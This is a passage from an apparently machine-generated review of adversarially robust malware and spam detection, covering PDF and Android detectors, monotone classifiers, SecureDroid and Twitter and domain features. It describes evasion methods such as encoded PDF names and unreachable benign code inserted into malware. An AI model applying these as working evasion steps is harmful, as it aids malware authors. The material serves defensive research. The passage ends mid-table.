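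The last attack was designed to hide PDFRate's conserved features. The PDF format lets a file spell a name in character codes, so that /JS becomes /#4a#53. A PDF reader decodes the name, but the open copy of PDFRate did not. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* lists this kind of spelling among common ways to hide PDF malware. The detector with only conserved features caught none of the files disguised this way, and the version with counts retrained on EvadeML caught 30%. Feature-space retraining caught all of them without the constraint and 98% with it.

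These results favour feature-space retraining over retraining with one particular attack program, however powerful that program seems. The contribution of conserved features is less clear. In the last attack, the detector could no longer extract some of them and still caught nearly everything, so it must have relied on other features. The unconstrained version may have done well because its training included malicious vectors with the script removed, which roughly match what PDFRate extracts from these files. Such vectors are normally unrealistic, but a flaw in PDFRate's parser allowed real malicious files to produce similar ones. Tong and colleagues suggest that conserved features may be only part of the solution.

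### Results for text, network traffic and Windows programs

The PDF experiments did not show whether feature-space retraining works outside PDF malware. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) used three kinds of data. For each, they trained models on examples from unrealistic attacks that take little compute, then tested the models against realistic attacks. The table gives the share of attacked inputs that each model still classified correctly.

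| Data | No special training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News articles | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Traffic from the Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 75.4% to 76.8% | 95.2% |

For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled important words and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. Training on misspellings helped a little against the synonym attack, but training for four times as long didn't close the gap.

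For traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, the unrealistic attack ignored the rules that link one feature to another, such as the number of packets and the number of bytes. Training a detector on this attack still protected it completely against the realistic one. Both attacks changed the same feature most, the bytes sent from port 443, so the unrealistic attack exposed the weakness that the realistic one exploited. However, even the realistic attack only changed features, though under tighter rules, and nobody tested it by sending altered traffic over a network.

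The Windows result is the most worrying for malware detection. The realistic attack, AIMED, edits the program and checks in a sandbox that it still works. Training the detector on examples from any of three feature-space attacks gave no useful protection against AIMED, even when Dyrmishi and colleagues used 6,000 examples instead of 1,500. One of the three attacks obeyed all the feature rules the researchers had identified, but it changed only the features that measure how often each byte occurs. AIMED also changed features that describe the functions a program imports. Obeying the rules therefore isn't enough if the simulated attack omits changes that a real attacker would make.

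Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the attacks' directions in feature space. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity between unrealistic and realistic attacks was at least 0.88 for text and botnet traffic but only 0.39 for Windows malware. The Windows attacks also differed in how far they moved a file. On average, AIMED moved it 42 times the distance to its nearest benign neighbour, while the feature-space attacks moved it about 2% of that distance or less.

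This comparison may be less favorable to feature-space training than the PDF experiments were. Tong and colleagues' attacker keeps lowering the score after crossing the threshold, so it can produce much larger changes. Also, the Windows malware detector was a random forest, but one of the three attacks was designed against a neural network because it needs a model whose score changes smoothly. A better feature-space attack might therefore have helped. But the realistic attack took 45 seconds per example and the fastest unrealistic one took 0.002 seconds, so defenders have a strong reason to want training with the faster attack to work.

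### When harmless content outweighs a conserved feature

A detector can miss a malicious file that still contains a conserved feature. In the earlier example, suppose retraining raises the score for a script from 3 to 5. Metadata, fonts and bookmarks now lower the total only to 2, so the detector still flags the file. But if the attacker adds two more harmless features that each subtract 1, the total falls to 0 and the detector accepts the file with its script unchanged.

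Retraining can make this harder, but ruling it out would bring back the false alarms of the detector that used only conserved features. Suppose a benign file and a malicious one have the same conserved features. An attacker who could change all the other features freely could make the two feature vectors identical, and the detector would have to flag both or neither. To be safe against such an attacker, the detector would have to flag every benign file whose conserved features match those of some malware. The retrained detectors raised fewer false alarms because the simulated attacker was penalized for each change, so they don't have to flag everything a less restricted attacker could produce. Their robustness of 87% to 100% depends on EvadeML not finding the remaining gaps.

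Another defence is to make the detector monotone, as Herzog and colleagues did for Android apps, so that adding harmless content can't lower the score. Microsoft credits researchers at UC Berkeley with applying this idea to malware detection, and says attackers routinely add harmless features to malware.

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues at Berkeley worked with more than a million Windows programs and judged by hand which way an attacker could easily change each type of feature. For example, an attacker can easily import an extra library but may need the ones already there. An attacker can also remove Microsoft's signature from a program but can't forge it, so the researchers set that feature to 1 when the signature is missing. That way, every easy change raises a feature's value. They turned counts into yes-or-no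 questions, such as whether the program opened at least 32 files, and merged two ways of importing the same library because an attacker could easily swap one for the other. They left out features that were easy to change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. They kept about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features.

Averaged over five test periods, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. It combines the effects of dropping features and requiring monotonicity, so it doesn't show how much either would reduce detection on its own.

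Incer and colleagues didn't test the detector with an attack, because the protection follows mathematically as long as the attacker makes only the changes they judged easy. That judgement is the weak point, because an attacker might manage a change they judged hard, such as rewriting the malware to use a different library. They accept this risk because they aim to make evasion harder.

They also combined the two detectors, flagging a program if either one did. This caught 73% of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%, nearly as much as the ordinary detector alone. The monotone detector caught 56%, and an attacker limited to the easy changes couldn't evade it. Only the ordinary detector caught the other 17%, so an attacker might get those files through. The combination seems better than the monotone detector alone, although both detectors need stricter thresholds to limit total false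 alarms.

Monotone detectors also work on PDFs. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* trained several on the Contagio archive, the source of Tong and colleagues' files. These detectors averaged 99% accuracy with false-positive rates under 2%, while an ordinary neural network had a false-positive rate of 0.07%. On 100,000 benign files, a monotone detector would raise up to 2,000 false alarms and the neural network about 70.

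The same work offers a narrower guarantee with a smaller trade-off. It divides a PDF into the branches directly below its catalog, such as /Pages and /Metadata, and covers attacks that insert anything into one branch or delete anything from one. During training, a mathematical analysis calculates an upper limit on the error that any such change could cause, and training reduces both this limit and the ordinary error. One resulting detector had a false-positive rate of 0.56%. On average across three such guarantees, the analysis proved for 92.27% of the malicious test files that no permitted change would hide them from detection.

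An attacker can still change more branches than the guarantee covers. To evade the detector this way, an improved version of EvadeML needed up to 21 times as many edits as against other detectors. A version adapted to the defence needed up to 3.7 times as many. Against reverse mimicry, however, the detector was only 2 percentage points better than the best alternative. The guarantee also covers changes that would break the malware, such as deleting the branch that launches its script. Conserved features could exclude such changes, which might further reduce false alarms.

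### How the detectors did on newer files

*Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* later tested the Hidost detector that Tong and colleagues had retrained with conserved features fixed and then released. On the Contagio files, its AUC was 99.84%, close to the original result, but its false-positive rate was 4.96%, which is far too high for most uses. Because the AUC was so high, raising the threshold would probably remove many of the false alarms, but it would also let some evasive files through.

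The next test used about 45,000 newer files. It included two versions of a new detector, along with a version of the detector with the branch guarantees that was more heavily protected than the one above. The last column gives the share of working reverse mimicry files that each detector caught.

| Detector | False positives, Contagio | False positives, newer files | Malware caught, newer files | Reverse mimicry caught |
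|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost, conserved features fixed in retraining | 4.96% | 12.59% | 97.31% | Over 50% |
| Neural network with branch guarantees | 1.89% | 25.28% | 97.04% | Over 50% |
| New detector, smaller text collection | 0.11% | 8.60% | 97.82% | 42% |
| New detector, larger text collection | 0.07% | 4.77% | 98.14% | 100% |

All four still caught about 97% or 98% of the malware, but they raised many more false alarms. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* attributes the increase to benign PDFs changing faster than malicious ones, and to the older defences concentrating on evasive malware and so handling ordinary documents less well. The table can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't include an ordinary Hidost detector without retraining. A company would also normally update its detector with newer files, which the test did not do.

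The new detector turns each object in a PDF into a short text description, which a language model converts into numbers. A neural network then processes these numbers together with the references between objects, so an inserted malicious object remains visible as a separate part of the file even when everything around it is benign. When the researchers averaged the numbers across objects and ignored the references, the detector caught none of the reverse mimicry files.

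Its best results call for some caution because the language model in the last row was trained on text that included the newer test files, though without their labels. The version trained without those files caught 42% of the reverse mimicry attacks, fewer than the older Hidost detector. But it had a lower false-positive rate than Hidost on both sets of files, so the new features seem to help with ordinary documents.

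The researchers also attacked the older detectors by directly changing their yes-or-no features. Hidost with conserved features fixed in retraining still caught 94% of the altered vectors from an attack that used the model's internals, and 71% from a genetic search that used only its scores. The network with branch guarantees caught 0% from the first attack and 81% from the second. Some of these vectors may not correspond to working malware, so the figures could understate how well the detectors would do against real files. The researchers ran similar attacks on the new detector's features, and its best version caught at least 98% of the altered inputs. But reverse mimicry was the only test with real files, and unlike EvadeML, it doesn't adjust to the detector's responses.

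## Android malware: estimating the cost of changes and learning which features change together

Finding conserved features in PDFs required a sandbox and a supply of malware that still worked. Several researchers working on Android apps have tried to use less testing. Some estimate how hard each feature is to change and use those estimates to select features. Others search large collections of apps for features that occur together, on the theory that an attacker can't change one without changing the other.

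### What an Android detector measures

Most features of an Android app come from its manifest or its code, as in DREBIN. The manifest lists the app's components, such as screens and background services, and its permissions. It also contains intent filters, which declare the requests from other apps that a component will answer. A detector can decompile the code to find API calls and network addresses.

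Attackers can usually add a feature more easily than remove one. An app can request a permission it never uses, and an extra API call can sit in code that never runs, but the malware may need the features it already has. Bostani (2025), in *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection*, gives the example of the SmsManager interface and the SEND_SMS permission, which together let an app send text messages. Malware that makes money from text messages can't simply drop either one.

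Adding features can still cause problems for an attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues never add intent filters, because an app registered to open PDF files will appear as an option whenever the user opens one. They also point out that defenders can detect and remove unused permissions, which would undo some of the manifest additions that Grosse and colleagues relied on.

Attackers can also try to hide a feature through obfuscation. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) tested this with DexGuard, but Bostani reports that the tool had little effect on the features that mattered most to the detectors. Attackers can instead start with a benign app and add malicious code to it, so that they don't have to remove anything.

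### SecureDroid

SecureDroid, which Lingwei Chen, Shifu Hou and Yanfang Ye presented in 2017, uses these differences in difficulty to choose a detector's features. Chen (2019), in *Intelligent Malware Detection Using File-to-file Relations and Enhancing its Security*, explains the method in detail. An attacker will want to change a feature that has a large effect on the verdict and costs little to change. The feature's importance to the attacker is therefore

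I(i) ∝ |wᵢ| / cᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of feature i in a linear classifier trained on all the features, and cᵢ is the cost of changing it. SecureDroid is more likely to keep a feature if it is less important to the attacker. The exact inverse of this formula would be infinite for a feature with no weight, so Chen uses

P(i) = λcᵢ(1 − ρ|wᵢ|)

where P(i) is the probability of keeping feature i. The weights run from 0 to 1 after rescaling, λ is 0.7 and ρ is 0.8. (This λ is unrelated to the one in WAFS.)

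Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.9 and costs 0.4 to change. SecureDroid keeps it with a probability of 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.28, or about 8%. If the same feature cost 1 to change, the probability would be 20%. A feature that also cost 1 but had a weight of only 0.1 would have a 64% chance. The formula therefore tends to discard informative features, and a single classifier built this way could lose a lot of accuracy. SecureDroid compensates by combining several:

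1. Train a classifier on all the features and record the weights.
2. Assign each feature a cost and calculate P(i).
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and keep the feature if the number is no higher than P(i).
4. Train a classifier on the features that remain, with extra emphasis on apps that earlier classifiers got wrong.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, rejecting any feature set that overlaps too much with an earlier one. Stop when the classifiers together cover enough of the features and are accurate enough on the training data.

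The classifiers then label each app by a weighted vote. The most informative features still appear in some classifiers, but rarely all in the same one, so an attacker has to change more features to evade detection.

Unlike WAFS, SecureDroid doesn't have to attack a classifier for every candidate feature set, but it calculates the probabilities from the first classifier's weights. When later classifiers lose some of the strongest features, they rely more on the rest. A feature that looked unimportant to an attacker in step 1 may be well worth changing by step 5.

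### Results, and the false alarms behind them

Chen tested SecureDroid on 8,046 apps from the security company Comodo, of which 3,317 were malicious. The 926 features covered permissions, intent filters, API calls and the types of object the code creates. The average app had 98 of them, and the simulated attackers could change between 10 and 50.

One attacker knew the detector and repeatedly added or removed a feature, weighing the damage to the detector against the cost of the change. After 50 changes, the ordinary classifier caught 13.6% of the malware, while SecureDroid's detection rate never fell below 80%. A cruder attacker copied features one at a time from the most similar benign app. After 50 changes, this reduced the ordinary classifier's detection rate to 6.0% and SecureDroid's to 70.1%. Chen calls the first attack the most effective because it needed the fewest changes to halve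 the ordinary classifier's performance, but the second attack did more damage to SecureDroid.

To check whether the cost formula helped, Chen compared SecureDroid with a similar ensemble that chose its features at random. The table shows the results under the first attack. The false-positive rates were calculated from the detection rate, accuracy and F1 score that the dissertation gives for each test, because its table does not include them.

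| Features changed | Random selection: malware caught | Random selection: false positives | SecureDroid: malware caught | SecureDroid: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.7% | 6.6% | 95.7% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 85.6% | 0.8% | 91.8% | 8.4% |
| 20 | 50.5% | 1.0% | 83.2% | 10.9% |
| 30 | 43.3% | 1.5% | 85.6% | 13.4% |
| 40 | 29.3% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 21.8% |
| 50 | 16.5% | 0.4% | 80.7% | 18.7% |

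The results don't show how much of SecureDroid's large advantage in detection rate came from choosing better features, because the detectors had very different false-positive rates. At 50 changes, SecureDroid flagged nearly one benign app in five, while the random ensemble flagged about one in 250. An attack on malware leaves the benign apps untouched, so it can't change the false-positive rate of a fixed detector. But the false-positive rates in the table vary a lot, which suggests that the detector or its threshold differed from one test to the next. A fair test would set both detectors to the same false-positive rate, as Zhang and colleagues did for WAFS.

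Chen also compared SecureDroid with other defences. Retraining on simulated attacks did slightly better than SecureDroid after 10 or 20 changes, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. After more changes, it did much worse. A detector whose features were selected for both accuracy and resistance to manipulation, the same two goals as in WAFS, also declined sharply as the attacker made more changes.

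### Who sets the costs

SecureDroid sets the cost of changing each feature by judgement, assuming that adding a feature is easier than removing one and that changing the code is easier than changing the manifest. It also assumes that an attacker would add features typical of benign apps and remove features typical of malware.

Since P(i) is proportional to cᵢ, any error in a feature's cost causes a proportional error in its selection probability. If all the costs are twice too high, the defender can halve λ to restore the intended probabilities. But if one feature's cost is five times too high relative to the others, SecureDroid will use that feature five times as often as it should. An attacker who discovers the mistake can then easily influence many of the classifiers at once by changing that feature.

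Researchers don't agree on how hard each feature is to change, either. Grosse and colleagues treated the manifest as easier to change than the rest of an app, while SecureDroid treats it as harder. Each view may be right in some settings, because the difficulty depends partly on what else the defender checks. Adding an unused permission is trivial if nobody checks for it, but if the defender removes unused permissions before running the detector, the attacker also has to add code that appears to use the permission.

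As with WAFS, the experiments couldn't show whether the costs were right, because the simulated attacker faced the defender's own costs and changed only feature vectors. Chen lists the reliance on such estimates as a limitation and later developed another system, DroidEye, partly to weaken these assumptions.

### Copying code from benign apps

Pierazzi and colleagues did alter real apps. Their attack copies pieces of working code from benign apps into malware, without deleting anything, so that the malware gains features typical of benign apps.

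To build a stock of code, they first took the 500 features that counted most strongly towards a benign verdict and looked for five benign apps containing each one. From each app, they cut out the code that produced the feature, along with the functions it called and the statements needed to set it up. They then inserted each piece into an almost empty app to see which other features came with it. They discarded any piece that made an app look more malicious overall.

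To disguise a particular malicious app, the attack program works as follows:

1. Rank the stored pieces of code by how much each would lower this app's score, counting only features that the app doesn't already have.
2. Skip any piece that would add more than one permission, or any permission that Android classifies as dangerous.
3. Keep selecting pieces until the predicted score is benign.
4. Insert them all, then check that the detector accepts the finished app.

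The inserted code never runs, because each piece depends on a condition that is always false. A cleaning tool could delete the code if it could prove that the condition is always false, so Pierazzi and colleagues built the conditions from logic puzzles that are extremely hard to solve. In 100 million trials, none of the puzzles had a solution that would have let the code run. They also checked that the altered apps could be installed and started in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. That test catches crashes but doesn't confirm that the malware still does harm. The indirect evidence for that is that the attack deletes none of the original code and runs none of the new code.

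They attacked two detectors, DREBIN's ordinary linear SVM and Sec-SVM, both trained on data from about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Sec-SVM is a hardened version from *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* that limits the weight of any single feature, so an attacker has to change more features to evade detection. The altered app only had to get past the threshold in the low-confidence attack, but it had to score well within the range of benign apps in the high-confidence attack.

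| | Ordinary SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Test malware caught before the attack | 5,330 of 5,952 | 4,108 of 5,952 |
| Apps altered without a software error, low confidence | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Apps altered without a software error, high confidence | 85.0% | 73.3% |
| Evasion among the apps altered without an error | 100% | 100% |

Pierazzi and colleagues report a success rate of 100%, excluding apps that their code-editing software couldn't process. They attribute those failures to bugs in the software, which a real attacker might fix. If those apps are counted as failed attacks, the success rate falls to between 73% and 90%. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds in most cases.

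Sec-SVM offered little protection overall. Before the attack, it already missed 31% of the test malware, compared with 10% for the ordinary SVM. Counting both the malware missed before the attack and the apps that escaped through the low-confidence attack, about 86% got past Sec-SVM and about 91% got past the ordinary SVM.

This attacker knew everything about the detector, but later attacks have needed less information. Bostani describes EvadeDroid, which also inserts code from benign apps but gets only a "malicious" or "benign" label from the detector for each version. Herzog and colleagues' 2026 experiments suggest that adding benign code still works against detectors that aren't monotone, although the researchers didn't build the altered apps.

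### What copied code does to the cost of a feature

Pierazzi and colleagues confirm that evading Sec-SVM takes more feature changes than evading the ordinary SVM. The average for Sec-SVM is more than 50, counting both the features the attacker wanted to add and those added as side effects. By the measures used in WAFS and SecureDroid, Sec-SVM is therefore much harder to evade. But the altered apps looked similar in size and complexity whichever detector they had to fool, and most fell within the normal range for benign apps. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates the protection.

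Estimating the cost of each feature separately can be misleading because attackers add pieces of code, which can each change several features at once. Suppose one piece of code adds ten features. Eight of them each lower the score by 1 point and the other two each raise it by 1 point, for a net reduction of 6. If each feature change is assigned a cost of 0.5, the estimated total is 5, which is far too high because the attacker can insert the code in a minute or two. The estimate can also be too low, because it assumes the attacker can add the eight helpful features without the two harmful ones, which may be impossible with real code.

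The number of changes also depends on the app. If the malware already has six of the ten features, inserting the code adds only four. A more realistic model would therefore start from the edits an attacker can make, as Zhang and colleagues suggested for WAFS, and assign costs to them. For Android apps, that requires a collection of usable code and a way to predict its side effects.

### Limiting changes by how features vary

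A defender can also use data to estimate which features are likely to change together. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, do this during adversarial training, which is similar to iterative retraining except that the simulated attacks take place continually while a neural network learns. The attacker can usually make any change δ to the feature vector as long as ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is a fixed limit. This treats a change to one feature the same as an equally large change to any other. Erdemir and colleagues replace it with

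‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε

where the matrix Ω makes some changes use up more of the limit than others. They try three ways of choosing it.

- An expert can list the features an attacker is able to change, and Ω then keeps the rest fixed. Erdemir and colleagues compare this to using conserved features.
- Ω can allow larger changes to features that have more influence on the verdict. This reflects what an attacker would like to change, which may not be what the attacker is able to change.
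- Ω can come from the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The size of a change is then √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), known as the Mahalanobis distance.

For the third option, suppose two features both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. Raising both by 1 gives a distance of about 1.0. Raising only one gives 2.3, even though the overall change is smaller. Raising one and lowering the other gives 4.5. The simulated attacker can therefore move the features a long way together but can hardly separate them.

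At each step of an attack, the program moves δ in the direction that most increases the network's error. If δ exceeds the limit, the program shrinks it to fit. The network then trains on the altered examples. Erdemir and colleagues altered 90% of the malicious examples this way and left the rest unchanged to preserve accuracy on ordinary malware.

The Windows malware experiments used the 2,381 features of the EMBER dataset and tested the networks on real programs altered by adding bytes. When the average size of the changes in training was about the same, every version with an adjusted limit stopped more attacks than the standard one. The expert's list generally did best, but the expert knew which three groups of features these attacks affected. The covariance of benign programs did nearly as well in most settings without that knowledge. This is encouraging, but adding bytes is a narrow kind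 of attack, and the results don't show how the method would handle changes to a program's own code.

For PDF malware, they trained on 135 PDFRate features and tested against EvadeML. The ordinary network withstood 11.1% of the attacks. Standard adversarial training produced most of the improvement, raising this to 87.4%, and using the covariance of benign files raised it to 92.9%. Accuracy without an attack fell from 99.5% to 97.6% with standard adversarial training and to 97.8% with the covariance.

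The method also stopped more attacks outside malware detection, on a model that assessed loan applications and a detector of Twitter spammers. In one test on the Twitter data, it raised the share of altered inputs that the detector caught from 40% to 81% and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Erdemir and colleagues also calculated mathematical guarantees for the Twitter detector's verdicts. The guarantees held for 35% of 1,000 spammers with the standard limit on changes, and for 80% with a limit based on covariance. The second figure is higher because the guarantee covers a different set of changes, not because the detector is stronger. That guarantee protects the defender only if attackers stay within that set.

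The argument that the covariance limit produces realistic examples assumes that the data follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). That may be a tolerable approximation for some measurements, but a permission is either present or absent. The method can also give a permission a value of 0.4, which no real app could have.

### Learning dependencies between Android features

Bostani, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Level Up with RealAEs*, look for more specific rules in Android data. Each feature shows that an app contains some item, such as a function or a permission. If an app needs two items together to work, their features should appear together too. An altered feature vector that breaks such a rule probably doesn't belong to any working app.

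The method extracts features from a large collection of apps and measures the statistical dependencies between them. It looks for perfect dependencies, in which two features should always occur together, and relatively strong dependencies, which are less strict. Many correlations are misleading, so the researchers use a graph-based algorithm called optimum-path forest to select those likely to be meaningful. During adversarial training, the simulated attacker then has to respect these dependencies as well as the usual limit on the size of the change. For example, if the method has learned that the SmsManager call and the SEND_SMS permission belong together, the attacker can't add one without the other.

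The 2022 experiments covered only DREBIN. Bostani extended them to four Android detectors and tested each against attacks that alter real apps. The table shows how much better adversarial training with the learned dependencies did than two other forms of adversarial training.

| Detector | Improvement over the standard limit | Improvement over the method of Erdemir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 9.3% | 4.7% |
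| DroidAPIMiner | 34.5% | 16.6% |
| RAMDA | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| R-PackDroid | 8.1% | 3.1% |

The dependencies helped every detector, but the benefit was about five times as large for DroidAPIMiner as for R-PackDroid. This fits Bostani's broader conclusion that the success of adversarial training depends on the combination of the features, the model's flexibility and the realism of the attacks. A defender therefore can't assume that a result for one Android detector will hold for another.

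Bostani also found that training on these feature vectors was more efficient than retraining on altered apps and generalised better to other attacks. Editing real apps is slow and covers only the kinds of edit that the defender has thought of. Dyrmishi and colleagues obtained a less hopeful result for Windows malware, where the simulated attack obeyed feature rules but left out important changes. They identified those rules themselves, whereas the Android method learned its rules from data, but the studies differ in many other ways, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

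The same dependencies can also be used to detect attacks, since an app whose features violate them may be an adversarial example. In tests with three attacks, this check identified 89.6% of the altered inputs. However, the tests included the manifest additions of Grosse and colleagues, and Bostani argues that such attacks often produce feature combinations that no plausible app would have. An attacker who copies complete pieces of code from benign apps also copies most of the related features, and should be much harder to catch this way.

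### Why features that occur together may not need each other

Correlations between features in existing apps don't show what would happen if an attacker built an app differently. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 apps use the same advertising library, which contains a particular API call and a particular network address. If no other app contains either, the two features look perfectly dependent in the data. But the call may work without the address, and an attacker could copy only the call. If the simulated attacker has to change both together, the detector never learns to recognise an app with just one of them.

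The JavaScript label under /Names in the PDF experiments is a real example. It accompanied the script throughout the training data, but the attack didn't need it.

A requirement between two features also often runs only one way, which a correlation can't show. Suppose 400 apps call SmsManager and all of them have the SEND_SMS permission, while another 100 apps request the permission without using it. An app needs the permission to send messages this way, but it can have the permission without sending any. An attacker can therefore add the permission alone. A rule that the two features must always change together would wrongly exclude this change.

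Even a genuine requirement may not restrict an attacker who adds code that never runs. A call to SmsManager needs the permission only when it runs. An attacker can put the call behind a condition that is always false, so that it changes the detector's features without needing the permission. The defender could look for calls that lack the matching permission, but the attacker would then be limited by that check rather than by what the malware needs to work.

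Learned dependencies help to show whether a working app could have a given set of features but, unlike conserved features, they don't show whether that app would still be malicious. If an attacker removes both the SmsManager call and the SEND_SMS permission, the app satisfies the dependency and may still run, but it can't send the text messages that made it profitable. Forbidding removals avoids this problem, but it also excludes attackers who replace one function with another.

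If a rule is missing, the detector trains on some impossible apps, which may waste capacity or raise more false alarms. If a rule is wrong, the detector never trains against some possible attacks, which an attacker can then use. A defender who doubts a rule can build an app that breaks it and run the app in a sandbox. If the app still does harm, the rule is wrong. If it doesn't, the rule may be right, but another way of editing the app might have worked.

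## Network traffic, malicious domains and spam accounts: features outside the attacker's control

A conserved feature is hard to change because the malware needs it. A feature can also be hard to change because someone else sets its value, or because changing it takes money or time. For example, a social network records when each account was opened. Spam would work equally well from an account with any opening date, but the spammer can't edit the record.

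Attackers have to find another way to carry out the attack if they want to drop a conserved feature, but they can get around a feature someone else controls by taking over something that already has a harmless-looking value. Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2013), in *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers*, mention a phishing attack in February 2010 that hijacked thousands of Twitter accounts, including a BBC correspondent's. A spammer who uses a hijacked account inherits its age and followers.

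### What it costs to look like an ordinary Twitter user

In an extension of a 2011 conference paper, Yang and colleagues studied how spammers got past existing detectors. They collected 485,721 Twitter accounts and searched their tweets for links to malicious or phishing pages, using a Google blacklist and a virtual machine that opened the links in a real browser. They then checked the candidates by hand and identified 2,060 spam accounts.

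They then rebuilt four published detectors. The best missed about a quarter of the spammers, and the worst missed about 40%. The missed spammers had follower counts like those of ordinary users and posted more than other spammers did. They may have been disguising themselves, but a detector that relies on follower counts will also miss any spammer who happens to have many followers. A disguise would have been easy, since eight websites sold followers for between half a cent and 5 cents each, and public tools could reword one message in hundreds of ways.

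Yang and colleagues call a feature robust if evading it would force spammers to change fundamentally how they operate, or would cost them a lot of money, time or other resources. They express this as

R(F) = C(F) − P(F)

where C(F) is the cost of evading feature F and P(F) is the profit from the spam that the evasion makes possible. Suppose a detector flags accounts that follow more people than they have followers. A spammer who wants to follow 2,000 people then needs 2,000 followers, which Yang and colleagues estimate would cost about $50. If each person followed brought in an average of 10 cents, the spammer would earn $200 and R would be −$150, so the feature would not be robust.

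They had no data on spammers' real profits, so they used their own judgement to rate each feature low, medium or high. The ratings don't always match their reasoning. They rated the ratio in this example medium, even though they concluded that a spammer can evade it for very little money.

The table shows their ratings for the ten features they added and for account age, which earlier detectors already used.

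| Feature | How a spammer could change it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | Buy or take over an old account | High |
| How many of the account's neighbours are linked to each other | Get strangers to follow each other | High |
| How often the account lies on the shortest path between two others | Choose more carefully whom to follow | High |
| Number of accounts followed, divided by their median follower count | Make about half of them popular accounts | High |
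| Share of followed accounts that follow back | Persuade strangers to follow back | Medium |
| Share of tweets sent by unregistered programs, and how many of those contain links or resemble each other (three features) | Post by hand | Medium |
| Average follower count and average tweet count of the accounts followed (two features) | Follow a few popular accounts | Low |
| Speed of following new accounts | Slow down | Low |

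A spammer can change the mean follower count of the accounts it follows much more easily than the median. Suppose a spammer follows 1,000 accounts with 100 followers each, then adds a celebrity with 10 million. The mean rises from 100 to about 10,090, but the median stays at 100. To raise the median, the spammer would have to follow roughly as many popular accounts as ordinary ones, which takes effort that could have gone into reaching likely victims. The median is therefore close to a conserved feature, because changing it makes the spam less profitable.

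With eight existing features, a random forest caught 73.7% of the spammers at a false-positive rate of 1.3%. Adding the ten new features raised the detection rate to 84.8% and cut the false-positive rate to 0.4%. Much of the gain may have come from features that are only moderately hard to change. Yang and colleagues calculated three rankings of the 18 features by predictive value. The share of tweets sent by unregistered programs came first in two and third in the other, while the median-based feature came 16th or 17th in all three. Spammers could probably evade the features about unregistered programs by writing software that posts through the ordinary website.

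The detector also flagged 70 of 3,500 newly collected accounts. Yang and colleagues count 62 of these as correct, but 25 of the 62 were promotional advertisers. When they labelled the training data, they counted advertisers as spammers only if the accounts posted malicious links. Excluding the advertisers leaves 37 accounts that were posting spam, or 53% of the 70.

Nobody attacked the new features in these tests, either with real accounts or by editing feature values. The data came from real spammers, some of whom had probably adapted to earlier detectors, but they had no reason to avoid features that no detector was using yet.

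### Which features of a domain an attacker can buy

An attacker who registers a domain name chooses the name and controls its entries in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. *Less is More* (Hajaj, Hason and colleagues, 2020) tested which features were still useful despite this control. It started with nine features common in earlier detectors and used 5,345 benign and 1,356 malicious web addresses.

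They trained a neural network on all nine, then took the malicious examples and changed one feature at a time across its possible range. They combined the resulting detection rates with their own judgement of how easily an attacker could make each change. Five features failed:

- **The name's length and entropy.** An attacker can register a different name. Hajaj and colleagues found that "ddcd.cc" was for sale and had an entropy typical of benign domains.
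- **The number of network addresses and the number of countries they are in.** An attacker can add more addresses to the domain's DNS records.
- **The variation in time to live (TTL).** This setting determines how long other computers keep a copy of a DNS record, and the domain's owner controls it.

They kept the longest run of a repeated character, the average TTL, and the times from the domain's creation to its expiry and to its last update. They call the last two semi-robust because an attacker would have to find and buy a suitable old domain to change them. But an attacker could also delay the expiry date by paying for more years in advance.

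The first two depend entirely on the attacker's choices. Hajaj and colleagues kept the average TTL because changing it alone barely affected the neural network's detection rate. This shows that the network didn't rely much on that feature, not that the feature is hard to change. A network trained on fewer features might rely on it more.

They then added four features that depend partly on other people:

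- **The reputation of the countries a page contacts.** A scanning service loads the page and lists the addresses it contacts. If a share b of the known web addresses associated with a country is benign, that country adds −log₂(b) to the score, divided by a measure of how common it is in the data. Before that division, a country with a benign share of 50% adds 1, and one with 25% adds 2.
- **The reputation of the networks a page contacts.** The calculation is the same, but for internet providers and large companies that run their own networks.
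- **The number of DNS changes that outside sensors have recorded.** Benign domains averaged 26 and malicious ones 8.
- **The validity period of the site's security certificate.** The feature is 0 if the site has no valid certificate.

An attacker can't change a network's reputation directly but can move the site to a network with a better one. An attacker can also get a free certificate just by proving control of the domain, so the certificate feature may offer less protection than Hajaj and colleagues suggest. They argue that attackers would avoid applying for a certificate because the checks would reveal their identity. In the tests, the detection rate fell as the certificate feature's value rose.

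The table shows the F1 scores for unmodified data, in percent. The extreme learning machine is a neural network with one hidden layer.

| Classifier | Nine usual features | Four kept | Four new | Four kept and four new | All thirteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
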